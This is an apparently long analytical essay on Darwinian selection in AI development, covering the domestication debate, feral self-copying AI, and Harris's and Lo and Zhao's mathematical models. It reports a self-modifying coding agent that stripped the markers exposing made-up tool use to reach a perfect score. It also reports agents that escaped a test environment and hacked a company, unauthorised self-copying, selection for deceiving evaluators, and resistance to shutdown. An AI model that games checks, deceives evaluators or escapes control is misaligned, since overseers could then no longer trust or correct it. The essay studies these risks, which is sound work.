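One of Godfrey-Smith's dimensions is the fidelity of inheritance. Offspring have to resemble their parents closely enough for an advantage to last, but exact copying would produce no new variants. The machinery that copies DNA gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, and proofreading and repair reduce the error rate in complex cells to generally no more than one in ten billion. A human cell copies some six billion letters when it divides, so it makes at most 0.6 mistakes on average. Variation must also be abundant, as it is where mutation and sex keep producing new combinations.

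A fitness landscape describes how well each possible design would do. It is smooth if similar designs have similar fitness, which allows a population to improve through small changes. For example, a bird with a slightly longer beak than its parents usually feeds about as well as they did. In a rugged landscape, small changes often ruin a design. A single wrong character, for instance, can stop a computer program from running.

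Competition is strong when one individual's extra offspring leave less room for those of others, as when plants fill a field. Success must also depend on the individual's own traits. If lightning kills one of two identical trees, the survivor will leave more seeds, but not because of any difference in their traits.

AI systems differ greatly on these dimensions. The table compares a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), whose developer decides what to release, with open models that thousands of users alter and share, and a hypothetical program that copies itself from machine to machine without help.

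| Dimension | Frontier model | Open models | Self-copying program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of inheritance | Varies, since developers may start again from scratch | High, since users usually change a model only slightly | Nearly perfect unless it edits itself |
| Abundance of variation | Few released versions | Thousands of altered versions | None from exact copying, potentially a lot from editing |
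| Smoothness of the landscape | Less important, since engineers can make large jumps | Fairly smooth for small changes in weights | Rugged for code, smoother for weights |
| Competition | Fierce between companies | Moderate, since users can keep many models | Strong once free machines run out |
| Dependence on its own character | Partial, since budgets and brands also matter | Partial, since fame also attracts users | High, apart from luck |
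| Who selects | The developer, then customers | Many users with different aims | Nobody |

The self-copying program isn't the most Darwinian in every respect. If it copies its files exactly, it resembles most computer viruses, which Boudry and Friederich class as marginal because they reproduce without a source of variation. It could spread widely and do a lot of damage without changing from one generation to the next.

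Open models come closer to ordinary inheritance than frontier models do. A user who trains a copy a little further changes some of its behaviour but keeps most of what it has learned. The original can also survive for a long time, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them after the developer has turned to newer models.

Animals mostly inherit from their parents alone, so their lineages branch like a tree. AI developers borrow from competitors and from much older systems, which tangles the branches. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once. Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection becomes weaker under these conditions. However, bacteria also exchange genes between lineages and still evolve resistance to antibiotics, so tangled descent doesn't prevent selection from acting on the parts that spread.

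For Boudry and Friederich, the most important dimension is whether intelligent agents direct the process. People can direct variation by designing changes they expect to work, and they can direct selection by choosing what to keep. In their view, directing selection matters more. A dog breeder who cannot control mutations can still breed only from gentle dogs.

### The argument from domestication

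Biologists most often call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it escapes that control. Boudry and Friederich note that house cats are only partly domesticated by this criterion, because most of them choose their own mates.

Hendrycks knows the difference between natural and artificial selection, but sets it aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that both meet Lewontin's conditions. But they object that Hendrycks predicts selfishness from what blind selection has produced in the wild, when AI systems have so far evolved under human control. OpenAI's staff decided what to build and release, whereas GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models.

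Breeding has made many kinds of dogs close to the opposite of selfish. People selected them for obedience and low aggression, and dogs that attacked humans were killed or kept from breeding. Developers could similarly reject models that showed signs of deceit or a desire for power, and those traits would then lower a model's fitness.

Fierce competition between breeders need not change this. If most customers are families with young children, the breeder with the gentlest dogs will sell the most. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers value safety and regulators require it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, the airline had to pay large settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become one of the safest sources of energy, despite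 early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

These examples show that competition doesn't always make a technology more dangerous, but they depend on particular conditions. A plane crash is hard to hide, and the passengers who choose an airline bear the risk themselves. Someone harmed by a company's AI may not be its customer and may never discover the cause. The nuclear industry is weaker evidence, because much of its safety came from strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that regulators can look for known faults in a reactor, such as a loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI could cause harm in many ways that nobody has listed.

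Domestication doesn't guarantee safety either. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Both populations would be fully domesticated, because people would control which individuals reproduced. If AI development is like breeding, we should therefore expect AI to have the traits its breeders select for, which may not include kindness to other people.

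The definition of domestication is also in dispute. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species have emerged from a wider range of interactions than human control alone, and that no earlier definition reliably separates them from other species. An AI lineage might likewise adapt to life among people without anyone controlling all its copying. Losing control of its reproduction would make hostile traits harder to remove, but wouldn't by itself create them.

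Whether a lineage is bred or naturally selected also affects its older members. A farmer can keep a rare breed of sheep out of affection, even if it produces less wool than a modern one. In a feral population, the old breed would have to survive on its own.

### Traits that breeders did not choose

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry criticised the comparison with domestication in their work on evolvable AI. Boudry quotes and answers their objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Boudry then condensed the answer into a letter to *PNAS* titled *Domesticated, not feral*, and the journal published the three researchers' reply in July 2026.

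One objection is that AI developers, unlike farmers, select for intelligence, which could undermine their control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An agent that writes software and uses the internet has more ways to act on its abilities, so the chess example doesn't show that developers could keep control of agents as their general intelligence increases. Such an agent might also work out what its developers are selecting for and behave accordingly, which no dog has been able to do with its breeder.

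Breeders also get traits they never wanted. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces produced dogs that have trouble breathing. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous, which breeders could not foresee because they didn't understand the genes involved. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that selecting AI for usefulness won't produce a desire to dominate, but argues that it favours sycophancy, or slavishly pleasing users. A sycophantic chatbot can confirm a person's delusions and make them more extreme. Because this harm comes from too much docility, dogs are a less reassuring example than they first appear.

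Darwin wrote that a human breeder "can act only on external and visible characters". In their reply, Müller and colleagues repeat their warning that developers will also have to judge complex AI from the outside, by its behaviour. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is risky but points out that breeders worked this way for thousands of years. Their choices weren't blind, even though they didn't understand genetics. But breeders had many generations in which to notice mistakes, and a bad potato harvest was unlikely to threaten the whole world.

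The Darwin Gödel Machine is an experimental system in which coding agents modify themselves. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests that version on programming tasks. Boudry classes this as breeding because people set the tests. But people who set the tests can still select a behaviour they don't want. Lo and Zhao describe a descendant that achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed when an agent had made up its use of a tool.

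Whether such a trait spreads depends on how often developers catch it. Suppose honest variants pass a test 80 per cent of the time, while variants that exploit a flaw in it pass 95 per cent of the time. Each round of selection multiplies the ratio of exploiters to honest variants by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. If exploiters start as 1 per cent of the population, they become the majority after 27 rounds. But if a separate check catches a fifth of the exploiters that pass, only 76 per cent of exploiters get through each round, and their share falls. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) similarly finds that selection favours both deception and ability when deceiving evaluators adds to fitness.

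Boudry and Friederich say that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect deception to build up over many generations without developers responding effectively. They also suspect that the argument is circular, since an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness from developers. This is a fair reply to predictions about scheming agents, but it doesn't cover cases like Avida, where evasion evolved without intent and continued until Ofria found a better test.

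Boudry thinks developers are keeping up with deceptive behaviour so far. When they find it, they retrain the model and select against it in later releases. Boudry also argues that current models only appear to deceive, because being believed has no effect on whether they are copied in future. That seems too strong. If a model passes a safety evaluation because its answers mislead the evaluators, the company may release it and build on it, and the misleading behaviour will have helped the model spread.

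Anyone can copy and alter an open model, so many people now do the selecting, and Müller and colleagues think this makes the process look more like ecology than farming. Even if a company selects for docility, online platforms may select for engagement and criminals for the ability to attack computers. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, whose differing tastes made breeds diverge. A person who develops an AI to spread spam is still choosing its traits, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive.

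This is a good reply to the claim that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. It is less reassuring about escape, because thousands of careful breeders can't make up for one who lets a dangerous system reproduce on its own.

### Feral AI

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources over many generations, they could become aggressive, seek dominance and resist people's attempts to switch them off. They call this a grave danger to human societies, but disagree with Hendrycks about whether a competitive market is enough to bring it about.

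Blind selection can already produce complex behaviour in software. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes a simulated world at Harvard's Kempner Institute with about a million grid cells and 10,000 agents. The researchers gave the agents no explicit goals or rewards, but some evolved to gather resources over long distances. This behaviour depended on rich sensory information and large, stable environments. The population was more Darwinian than any commercial line of models, although it evolved inside a world the researchers had built.

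Müller and colleagues think uncontrolled evolution could come soon. They cite one experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and another in which models made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. These results show that some systems can copy themselves, but not that the copies have begun to evolve.

The same distinction applies to an incident in July 2026, which a reader raised in a comment below Boudry's essay. Agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People had lost control of what the agents did, but they would have lost control of the agents' evolution only if the agents had gone on to produce varying copies of themselves.

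Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, through an accident or a malicious release. He accepts that attempts to destroy them would select for resistance, but expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe, because defenders have contained computer viruses for decades and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

Boudry mentions an important exception, that early humans helped wipe out several species of large animals. Those animals faced a much more intelligent species, and people might be in the same position if they faced highly capable feral AI. Boudry answers that feral systems would also have to compete with domesticated ones working for us. This would protect people only if the domesticated systems were about as capable as the feral ones and remained loyal.

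A reader of the same essay points out that feral animals differ from wild ones. Feral dogs descend from animals that people bred, and many still wag their tails and are more likely to lick a person than bite. An escaped AI might similarly keep much of its trained docility at first. Whether the docility persisted would depend on how many generations passed and whether docile copies reproduced more slowly than the others.

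The two sides also disagree about what to do while the danger is uncertain. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that caution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuels. But Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides now disagree mostly about how near the danger is and how far regulation should extend beyond such a ban.

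### Evolution that an AI directs

An AI lineage that escaped human control would not necessarily return to blind selection. Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent systems might plan their own changes, choosing which features to develop or discard. Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* compares the speed of Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed adaptation. In the Darwinian version, each lineage inherits a fixed behaviour. In the Lamarckian version, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. In the agent-directed version, they also try out variants of themselves and keep the best one before learning further.

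The model is abstract, but it works like a plant with two kinds of seed, one that grows only in wet years and one that grows only in dry years. If 60 per cent of years are wet, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run makes 60 per cent of its seeds for wet years. A lineage that made only wet-year seeds would die out in the first dry year. When the chance of a wet year is p and a lineage makes a share f of its seeds for wet years, the growth it loses per generation is

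R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Suppose the chance of a wet year rises permanently from 40 to 60 per cent. Plants that still make 40 per cent of their seeds for wet years lose 0.6 ln 1.5 + 0.4 ln(2/3) ≈ 0.081, or about 8 per cent of their growth in each generation. In Lo and Zhao's simulation, one individual in 10,000 already has the right behaviour when the environment changes. They measured how many generations the population needed, on average, to eliminate 99 per cent of the lost growth:

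- 145 in the Darwinian version
- 22 in the Lamarckian version, where learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation
- 6.2 in the agent-directed version, where one variant first closes a random share of the gap, up to a half
- 3.9 in the agent-directed version with ten variants per generation

Darwinian selection is slow here mostly because well-adapted individuals start out rare. With an advantage of 0.081 per generation, they need about 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. If they had started as one in ten, the whole process would have taken roughly 60 generations. The Lamarckian population doesn't have to wait for them to spread, because everyone else is learning. After 22 generations, the gap has shrunk to about 10 per cent of its original size (0.9²²), and the lost growth depends roughly on the square of the gap.

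The ranking also depends on how effective learning is. In this example, the Lamarckian population has the higher long-run rate only if learning closes more than 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation. The model leaves out new mutations and assumes that every variant is an improvement, although many real changes to AI systems make them worse. It also measures time in generations, so a process that needs fewer generations could still take longer if each one required months of training.

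Faster adaptation is useful only if the system adapts towards the right target. Lo and Zhao prove that a lineage with a mistaken evaluator will converge on the evaluator's target and stay there, and that trying more variants only gets it there sooner. In the plant example, if the evaluator wrongly aims for 50 per cent wet-year seeds, the lineage quickly reaches 50 per cent and its measured progress looks excellent. The advantage of correctly adapted plants then falls from 8 per cent per generation to about 2, so they need about 450 generations to reach half the population, compared with 114 if the others had never learned. A mistake can therefore stay hidden for much longer with a nearly correct evaluator than with none.

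In this model, natural selection eventually corrects the breeder's mistakes, because the right behaviour leads to more reproduction in the real environment. That may not be true for AI. If escaped systems reproduced most by stealing computing power, natural selection would favour theft, and an evaluator working for people would be trying to counteract that selection.

### What would make AI development more Darwinian

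Rana and Singh offer a practical way to judge when an AI deployment is becoming an evolving lineage. Assessors would check whether it can create new instances on its own, keep prompts, memories or code that its successors inherit, and vary this inherited material by rewriting or merging it. They would also look for selection pressures, such as market performance or the need to evade removal, and for access to outside resources such as browsers and cloud computers.

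An agent that remembers its work, revises its instructions and uses the internet already has several of these properties. It remains domesticated as long as people decide which versions to run and can shut down the rest. Rana and Singh therefore propose that developers record each system's ancestry, make every variant revocable, and prevent agents from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision.

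The most important change would be if systems could reproduce without human approval. For example, an agent might earn money online, rent servers and start altered copies of itself, and the most profitable copies would make the most further copies. Customers would still influence which traits spread, because the agents would have to sell something. If the agents could steal computing power instead, customers would lose that influence, and avoiding detection would matter more than being useful.

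More generations and more heritable variation would strengthen the effect. A single escaped copy that never changed would be a security problem, but a million slightly different copies could also adapt to countermeasures. Older versions would then keep running only while they could pay for machines or take them, even if their developers had intended to preserve them.

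## A mathematical model of AI systems that design their successors

An AI system that designs its successor can change far more at once than a mutation usually changes in an animal. Much of the mathematics of natural selection assumes that offspring closely resemble their parents, so it may not apply to such a system. The Price equation and Fisher's theorem show where that assumption matters.

### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

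The Price equation, used earlier for deceptive agents, adds the effect of selection to the effect of differences between parents and offspring. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Here z is still the trait, but w is now relative fitness, a parent's number of offspring divided by the population average. To derive the equation, suppose a parent makes up a share q of the population. Its offspring make up a share wq of the next generation, and their trait is z + Δz. The new average trait is the sum of wq(z + Δz) over all parents, and the old average was the sum of qz. Because w averages 1, the difference is the covariance of w and z plus the average of wΔz.

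The derivation does not limit the size of Δz, so the equation holds however much children differ from their parents. It is an identity, and some critics have compared it to a footballer's advice to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to be told exactly this, and that the equation likewise defines selection without predicting its results. To make predictions, we also need to know how children will differ from their parents, which is hard to know in advance for a self-designing AI.

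Fisher's theorem comes from treating fitness itself as the trait. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which is never negative. If f is a program's number of offspring and f̄ is the average, then

Δf̄ = Var(f)/f̄ + E(fΔf)/f̄.

Suppose half the programs in a population have fitness 1 and half have fitness 3. The average fitness is 2 and the variance is 1. If all children are as fit as their parents, three-quarters of the next generation have fitness 3 and the average rises to 2.5, a gain of Var(f)/f̄ = ½. But if the programs of fitness 3 design children of fitness 2, the average falls to 1.75, even though selection is as strong as before.

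Ronald Fisher stated the theorem in 1930. In modern terms, natural selection acting through gene frequencies raises mean fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Only genetic variance counts because offspring do not inherit every cause of their parents' success. *The Price Equation Program* derives a similar result by dividing the variance in fitness into a part that an inherited factor predicts and a part due to the environment. Only the first part contributes to the change that reaches the next generation. An AI model might spread because it is well designed or because its developer had spare machines, but its successors inherit only the design.

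In 1972, George Price showed that Fisher's theorem is correct but covers only the part of the change in average fitness that is due to selection. Many readers had taken it to mean that average fitness always rises. Average fitness rises only if the other part, E(fΔf)/f̄, is zero, positive or too small to cancel the gain from selection. Small or rare mutations usually satisfy this condition, but a complete redesign may not.

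Large mutations can change which type wins even in ordinary biological models. Suppose fitness forms a bell-shaped peak around the best design, and offspring differ from their parents by random amounts. If the peak is narrow, many offspring land on its slopes, where fitness is lower. Harris's 2026 paper on self-designing AIs gives a formula for the resulting growth rate. With two varying traits and a mutation variance of 1, a population on a peak of height 3 and squared width 2 grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation. On a peak of height 2.2 that is about two and a half times as wide, it grows by a factor of 1.65. The population on the lower peak therefore wins, an effect known as survival of the flattest.

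### Programs on an infinite tree

Harris's model, published in April 2026, replaces random mutation with design. Every possible program is a point on an infinite tree, and the branches below it lead to the programs it might design. The process starts from the program at the root. People set each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants receive. A program with fitness 2 has two successors for each running copy, and a program with fitness 0 has none.

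If program n has y(n) running copies and a proportion Q of its successors are program m, the next generation contains

y(m) = Q × f(n) × y(n)

copies of m. The program determines Q by the way it designs its successors, and people determine f. Harris then divides by the total to find each program's share of the population. Multiplying every fitness by the same number therefore makes no difference to the shares.

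Each program runs for only one generation, and no branch leads back up the tree, so even an exact copy occupies a new point further down. An old program can therefore keep running only through copies, although it may have many descendants that are nothing like it. This makes the model useful for distinguishing the survival of a lineage from the survival of the program that founded it.

### Why long-run growth cannot rise along a line of descent

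A program's own fitness is a poor guide to how its lineage will do. It might have many successors that are all failures, or a few that lead to a great improvement. Harris therefore defines the lineage exponent, the factor by which all of a program's descendants multiply per generation in the long run:

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows.

Z(s) is the total number of descendants after s generations, starting from one copy. For example, if the average fitness within a lineage alternates between 1 and 4, the lineage quadruples every two generations and its exponent is 2.

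A descendant cannot have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because all of the descendant's own descendants are also the ancestor's. Suppose a program of fitness 1 designs an excellent successor only one time in a thousand, and that successor's line doubles every generation. After ten generations, the line has grown by a factor of 1,024, which offsets the one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it. From then on, the original program's descendants grow in number at least as fast as that line, so the original program's exponent is also at least 2.

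However, the exponent can fall. In one of Harris's examples, the root has fitness 1, and every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter than itself and one less fit. The first step changes fitness by ½, the next by ¼, then by ⅛, and so on. The root's successors therefore have fitness 1½ and ½. The fittest line of descent from the first approaches fitness 2, while the fittest line from the second approaches only 1. Their exponents are 2 and 1, so the second successor's descendants eventually become a negligible share of the population.

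The same thing happens among the fitter successor's descendants. Harris calls this process winnowing. Eventually, nearly the whole population descends from the best program of any given early generation. But no program in this tree copies itself, so that ancestor stopped running long ago and is preserved only through its descendants.

According to Harris, a trait takes over if the programs that have it grow at a higher long-run rate than those that lack it. If the two rates are equal, small differences can still decide the outcome. For example, a line whose fitness is always 1 and a line whose fitness is ½, then ⅔, then ¾ and so on both have a long-run growth rate of 1, but the second shrinks to a hundredth of its starting size after 99 generations, and its share of the population tends to zero.

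### Why fitness need not increase

Suppose every program designs a single kind of successor that is half as fit as itself. Fitness falls from 2 to 1, then to ½, and continues towards zero. All the programs running at any one time are identical, so there is no variance in fitness for selection to act on, and the whole change comes from the second term of the Price equation. Adding variation does not prevent this decline if every available successor is less fit than its parent, because selection can only increase the share of programs that some earlier program has designed.

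Fitness in this model is the computing power people provide. A capable AI would presumably try to design a better successor, but it might misjudge what people want or make improvements that nobody rewards. It might also design a successor that works well but is bad at designing the next one.

Fitness may also never settle. Harris describes a single line of programs whose fitness alternates between 1 and 2 over longer and longer periods. If each period is long enough to outweigh all the earlier ones, even the average growth since the beginning keeps moving between values close to 1 and values close to 2. The lineage exponent does not exist in this case, so Harris uses separate upper and lower limits instead.

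### Two conditions on copying

The weaker of two possible remedies, which Harris calls η-preservation, requires every program to have at least a fixed probability η of producing a successor as fit as itself. Each program can meet this requirement by proposing itself as one of its own successors.

This condition guarantees a minimum rate of long-run growth. A program of fitness f has f successors, and at least ηf of them are no less fit than it is. If we follow only those successors, and then only their equally fit or fitter successors, this part of the lineage multiplies by at least ηf each generation. In the long run, the whole population's average growth per generation, taken as a geometric mean since the start, is therefore at least η times the highest reachable fitness. If that maximum is 10 and η is 0.1, the guaranteed growth factor is 1, which means no growth.

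Mean fitness can also keep fluctuating under η-preservation. In one version of an example in Harris's paper, a main line of programs has fitness 1, and half of each main-line program's successors continue the line. The other half start side branches, with fitness ½ if their parent belonged to an odd-numbered generation and 0 if it belonged to an even-numbered one. Half the successors of a program with fitness ½ also have fitness ½, and the other half have fitness 0. Mean fitness ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.625 forever.

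The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to make a locked copy of itself with probability at least η. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. An ordinary copy could design a worse successor and lose its parent's fitness. A locked copy can design neither a worse successor nor a better one, which makes it the kind of exact replicator that Hintze described as unable to evolve.

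If there is a limit to the fitness that programs can reach, η-locking makes the population's mean fitness converge to the highest reachable value, and nearly all programs end up close to it. Suppose the maximum is 10 and η is 0.1. The group of locked programs with fitness above 9.5 grows by a factor of more than 9.5 each generation, while the rest of the population grows by a factor of at most 9.5. Programs with fitness of 9.5 or less cannot exceed that rate. An unlocked program with fitness 10 has ten successors, but at least one is a locked copy that joins the first group, which leaves at most nine. The first group therefore comes to make up nearly all of the population. The same argument works with 9.9 or 9.99 in place of 9.5, so mean fitness must approach 10.

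### What locked copies preserve

Consider a program of fitness 2 that makes a locked copy with probability 0.1. Otherwise it designs a child of fitness 1, which then only copies itself. For each original program, the first generation contains 0.2 locked copies and 1.8 children. The locked copies double every generation while the number of children stays the same, so after t generations the locked copies' share is

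0.2 × 2^(t−1) / (0.2 × 2^(t−1) + 1.8).

The original design's share of the population is 10 per cent after one generation, 64 per cent after five and 98 per cent after ten. Mean fitness drops from 2 to 1.1 at first because most of the successors are worse, but copying preserves the original design, and by the tenth generation the mean has recovered to 1.98.

If the child has fitness 3 instead, the 1.8 in the denominator becomes 1.8 × 3^(t−1). The locked copies of the original then make up 2 per cent of the population after five generations and 0.3 per cent after ten. The number of copies still doubles every generation, because the model's population is unlimited. But if people divide only 10,000 machines according to these shares, the copies have about 29 machines after ten generations. After twenty, their share is half a machine, so they would probably disappear.

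Both versions of the example satisfy η-locking, and in both the population approaches the highest fitness available. In the first version, the original program survives because it happens to be the fittest. In the second, it makes locked copies just as reliably, but its child outcompetes them.

In another of Harris's examples, a better program always appears. The first program has fitness ½, the second ⅔, the third ¾, and so on towards a limit of 1 that no program reaches. Each makes a locked copy with probability η and otherwise designs the next program in the series. With η = 0.1, the shares are as follows:

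| Generations since the first program | All locked copies together | Locked copies of the first program | Locked copies of the fifth program | Locked copies of the commonest program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | none yet | 10% |
| 5 | 32% | 2.2% | 7.6% | 8.1% |
| 20 | 75% | 0.0004% | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| 50 | 97% | practically zero | 0.09% | 4.5% |

Locked copies of earlier programs together take over the population, but the share held by copies of any one program eventually becomes negligible. After five generations, the most common locked copies are those of the fourth program. After twenty they are those of the tenth, and after fifty those of the seventeenth.

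Copying therefore preserves the fitness a lineage has reached, but it preserves a particular ancestor only until something fitter appears. This is a problem for proposals to keep old AI models by letting them reproduce alongside new ones. If people allocate machines by performance, an old model with a guaranteed right to copy itself will still gradually disappear once better models exist. To survive, it would need a guaranteed share of machines or a place in an archive that does not compete for them.

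In the last row, only about 3 per cent of programs are still designing anything new after fifty generations, and under bounded fitness this share tends to zero. A population that satisfies Harris's condition eventually consists almost entirely of programs that never change, so the condition preserves achieved fitness partly by nearly stopping self-improvement.

The guarantee fails if fitness has no upper limit. Each breakthrough could then be so much fitter than its predecessors that its successors immediately outnumber every older locked copy. If 10 per cent of those successors are locked copies, 1 per cent are the next breakthrough and the rest do not work, almost 89 per cent of the population can be useless in every generation. Mean fitness still reaches arbitrarily high values because the working minority is so fit. Harris does not know whether the mean can also keep returning to low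 values in such cases.

### Fitness, usefulness and deception

In this model, a program's fitness can differ from its usefulness to people. Harris treats usefulness as partly unpredictable and considers the average usefulness of programs at each level of fitness. If this average changes smoothly with fitness, then under η-locking and bounded fitness, the population's expected usefulness converges to the average at the highest reachable fitness. That may be much lower than the average at some lower fitness. For example, suppose the highest reachable fitness is 10, and assistants become more useful up to a fitness of 8 but gain further resources only by flattering their users. The population will still move from 8 to 10.

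Another problem is that convergence means only that nearly all programs have high fitness, so a few can still be very bad. If each program independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe by itself, and a million run at once, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is catastrophic. Harris's result about expected usefulness excludes such cases because it assumes that average usefulness stays within limits.

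The paper's best-known application concerns deception. Each program now has two separate features, its real capability and its strategy for deceiving human evaluators. Its fitness is the sum of what each contributes:

f = f(capability) + f(deception).

Harris assumes that the two features evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Under η-locking and bounded fitness, total fitness converges to its maximum. Because total fitness is the sum of the two features' independent contributions, both contributions also rise to their highest reachable values.

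Suppose capability can add up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception up to 2. A fully capable honest program has fitness 10, and an equally capable deceptive one has fitness 12. If they start in equal numbers and both produce only exact copies, there is about one honest program for every six deceptive ones after ten generations, and about one for every 95 after 25. The honest programs remain as useful as before, but their share shrinks because evaluators give more computing power to programs that appear better than they are.

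Under the same theorem, the population converges on honesty if evaluators catch most deception and punish it severely enough that the honest strategy contributes the most to fitness. The result depends on whether deception increases fitness on average, as in the earlier example where a separate check removed a fifth of the programs that exploited a test. Harris's additive formula also leaves out any way that deception reduces capability, such as through the effort of keeping a false story consistent. A large enough reduction would shrink or remove deception's advantage.

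Harris suggests that basing reproduction on automated measurements, such as benchmark scores, could remove the selection pressure to deceive people, but acknowledges that programs might still exploit flaws in the measurements. Ofria's programs in Avida evolved to evade an automatic test, so taking people out of the process does not prevent evasion. Removing people also makes some qualities harder to assess. An automated test can check whether a program sorts a list correctly, but judging whether an answer gives a worried patient good advice depends largely on people.

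### What the model leaves out

The programs in Harris's model do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people do. They also cannot change how they design successors as the population changes. A program that makes locked copies 10 per cent of the time does so whether it is thriving or close to extinction. A real AI system might make more copies of itself when a rival appeared, or take fewer risks with its successors once it was ahead.

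In Lo and Zhao's model of agent-directed evolution, an agent chooses how many variants of itself to try in each generation. More variants always speed up adaptation, but each adds less than the one before. On the easiest problems, the gain from n variants is proportional to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n. Ten variants therefore give about 2.9 times the gain of one, and 10,000 give only 9.8 times. On harder problems, the gain has a ceiling.

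An agent that cares only about speed will try as many variants as its resources allow. Lo and Zhao give the example of OpenAI's use of roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. An agent that wants to limit its use of resources will stop much sooner. With the learning rate and difficulty from their earlier simulation, if trying a variant takes a tenth of the resources of a round of learning, trying three variants per generation uses the fewest resources overall. Such an agent tries fewer variants when problems are harder, because each attempt achieves less.

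Their model also shows how an old lineage can last by changing its behaviour. In the simulation described earlier, the descendants of the few well-adapted individuals eventually replace everyone else if behaviour is fixed. If the rest of the population, the old lineage, can learn, the well-adapted group typically grows only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000 before its advantage disappears. The old lineage still makes up nearly the whole population, but it no longer behaves as it did. In Harris's tree, too, a lineage can survive even if none of its members resembles the founder.

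Each program in the tree has one parent, so the model excludes some other ways earlier systems could persist, such as through merged code or partial reuse. A trait can appear in unrelated branches only if programs in each branch design it separately.

Each program's fitness is also fixed, regardless of which other programs are running. This rules out the kind of coexistence found in the long-term *E. coli* experiment, where each of two types does better when it is rare. An old AI model might similarly keep a small group of users because it was cheap, or because few other models did a particular job. Its fitness would then rise as it became rarer, so its copies would not necessarily disappear.

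Throughout the model, people control the programs' fitness, f, through how they allocate computing power. They can therefore change which programs succeed, and could decide to support an old program for reasons other than its performance. If programs obtained their own machines, the equations for growth and takeover could still apply, but people would no longer choose the values of f, so Harris's advice to reward objective performance would be of little use.

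## What AI development keeps of its earlier versions

Some experimental AI systems that improve themselves keep their old versions, because an old version can be a better starting point for further work than its descendants. Companies that sell access to AI models keep old versions for other reasons, often in a form customers can't use.

### Self-improving programs that store their ancestors

In 2003, Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems. An extra testing tool, for instance, may help an agent in one setting and hinder it in another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with an experiment.

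Each agent in their system is a folder of code that controls how a language model works on programming tasks, including which tools it has and how many attempts it makes. The language model in the main experiment was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its weights never changed. The search began with one simple agent, which could run commands and edit files, and then repeated four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
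2. Another language model studies a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes this change into its own code, which produces a child.
3. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on 200 in all if it is among the strongest.
4. A child that still runs and can still edit code joins the archive with its score. The system discards any other child.

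In the run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the system produced 80 children, of which 41 could still edit code. None of them replaced its parent in the archive.

The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four such children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves only 20 per cent and has no children has a weight of 0.047, so the system picks it about half as often. But once the better agent has ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045, and the weaker agent becomes slightly more likely to have the next child.

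The best agent in the archive eventually solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent at the start. On the whole of Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also ran simpler versions of the system, with these results (the Polyglot scores are for a sample of 50 tasks):

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
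|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Builds only on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

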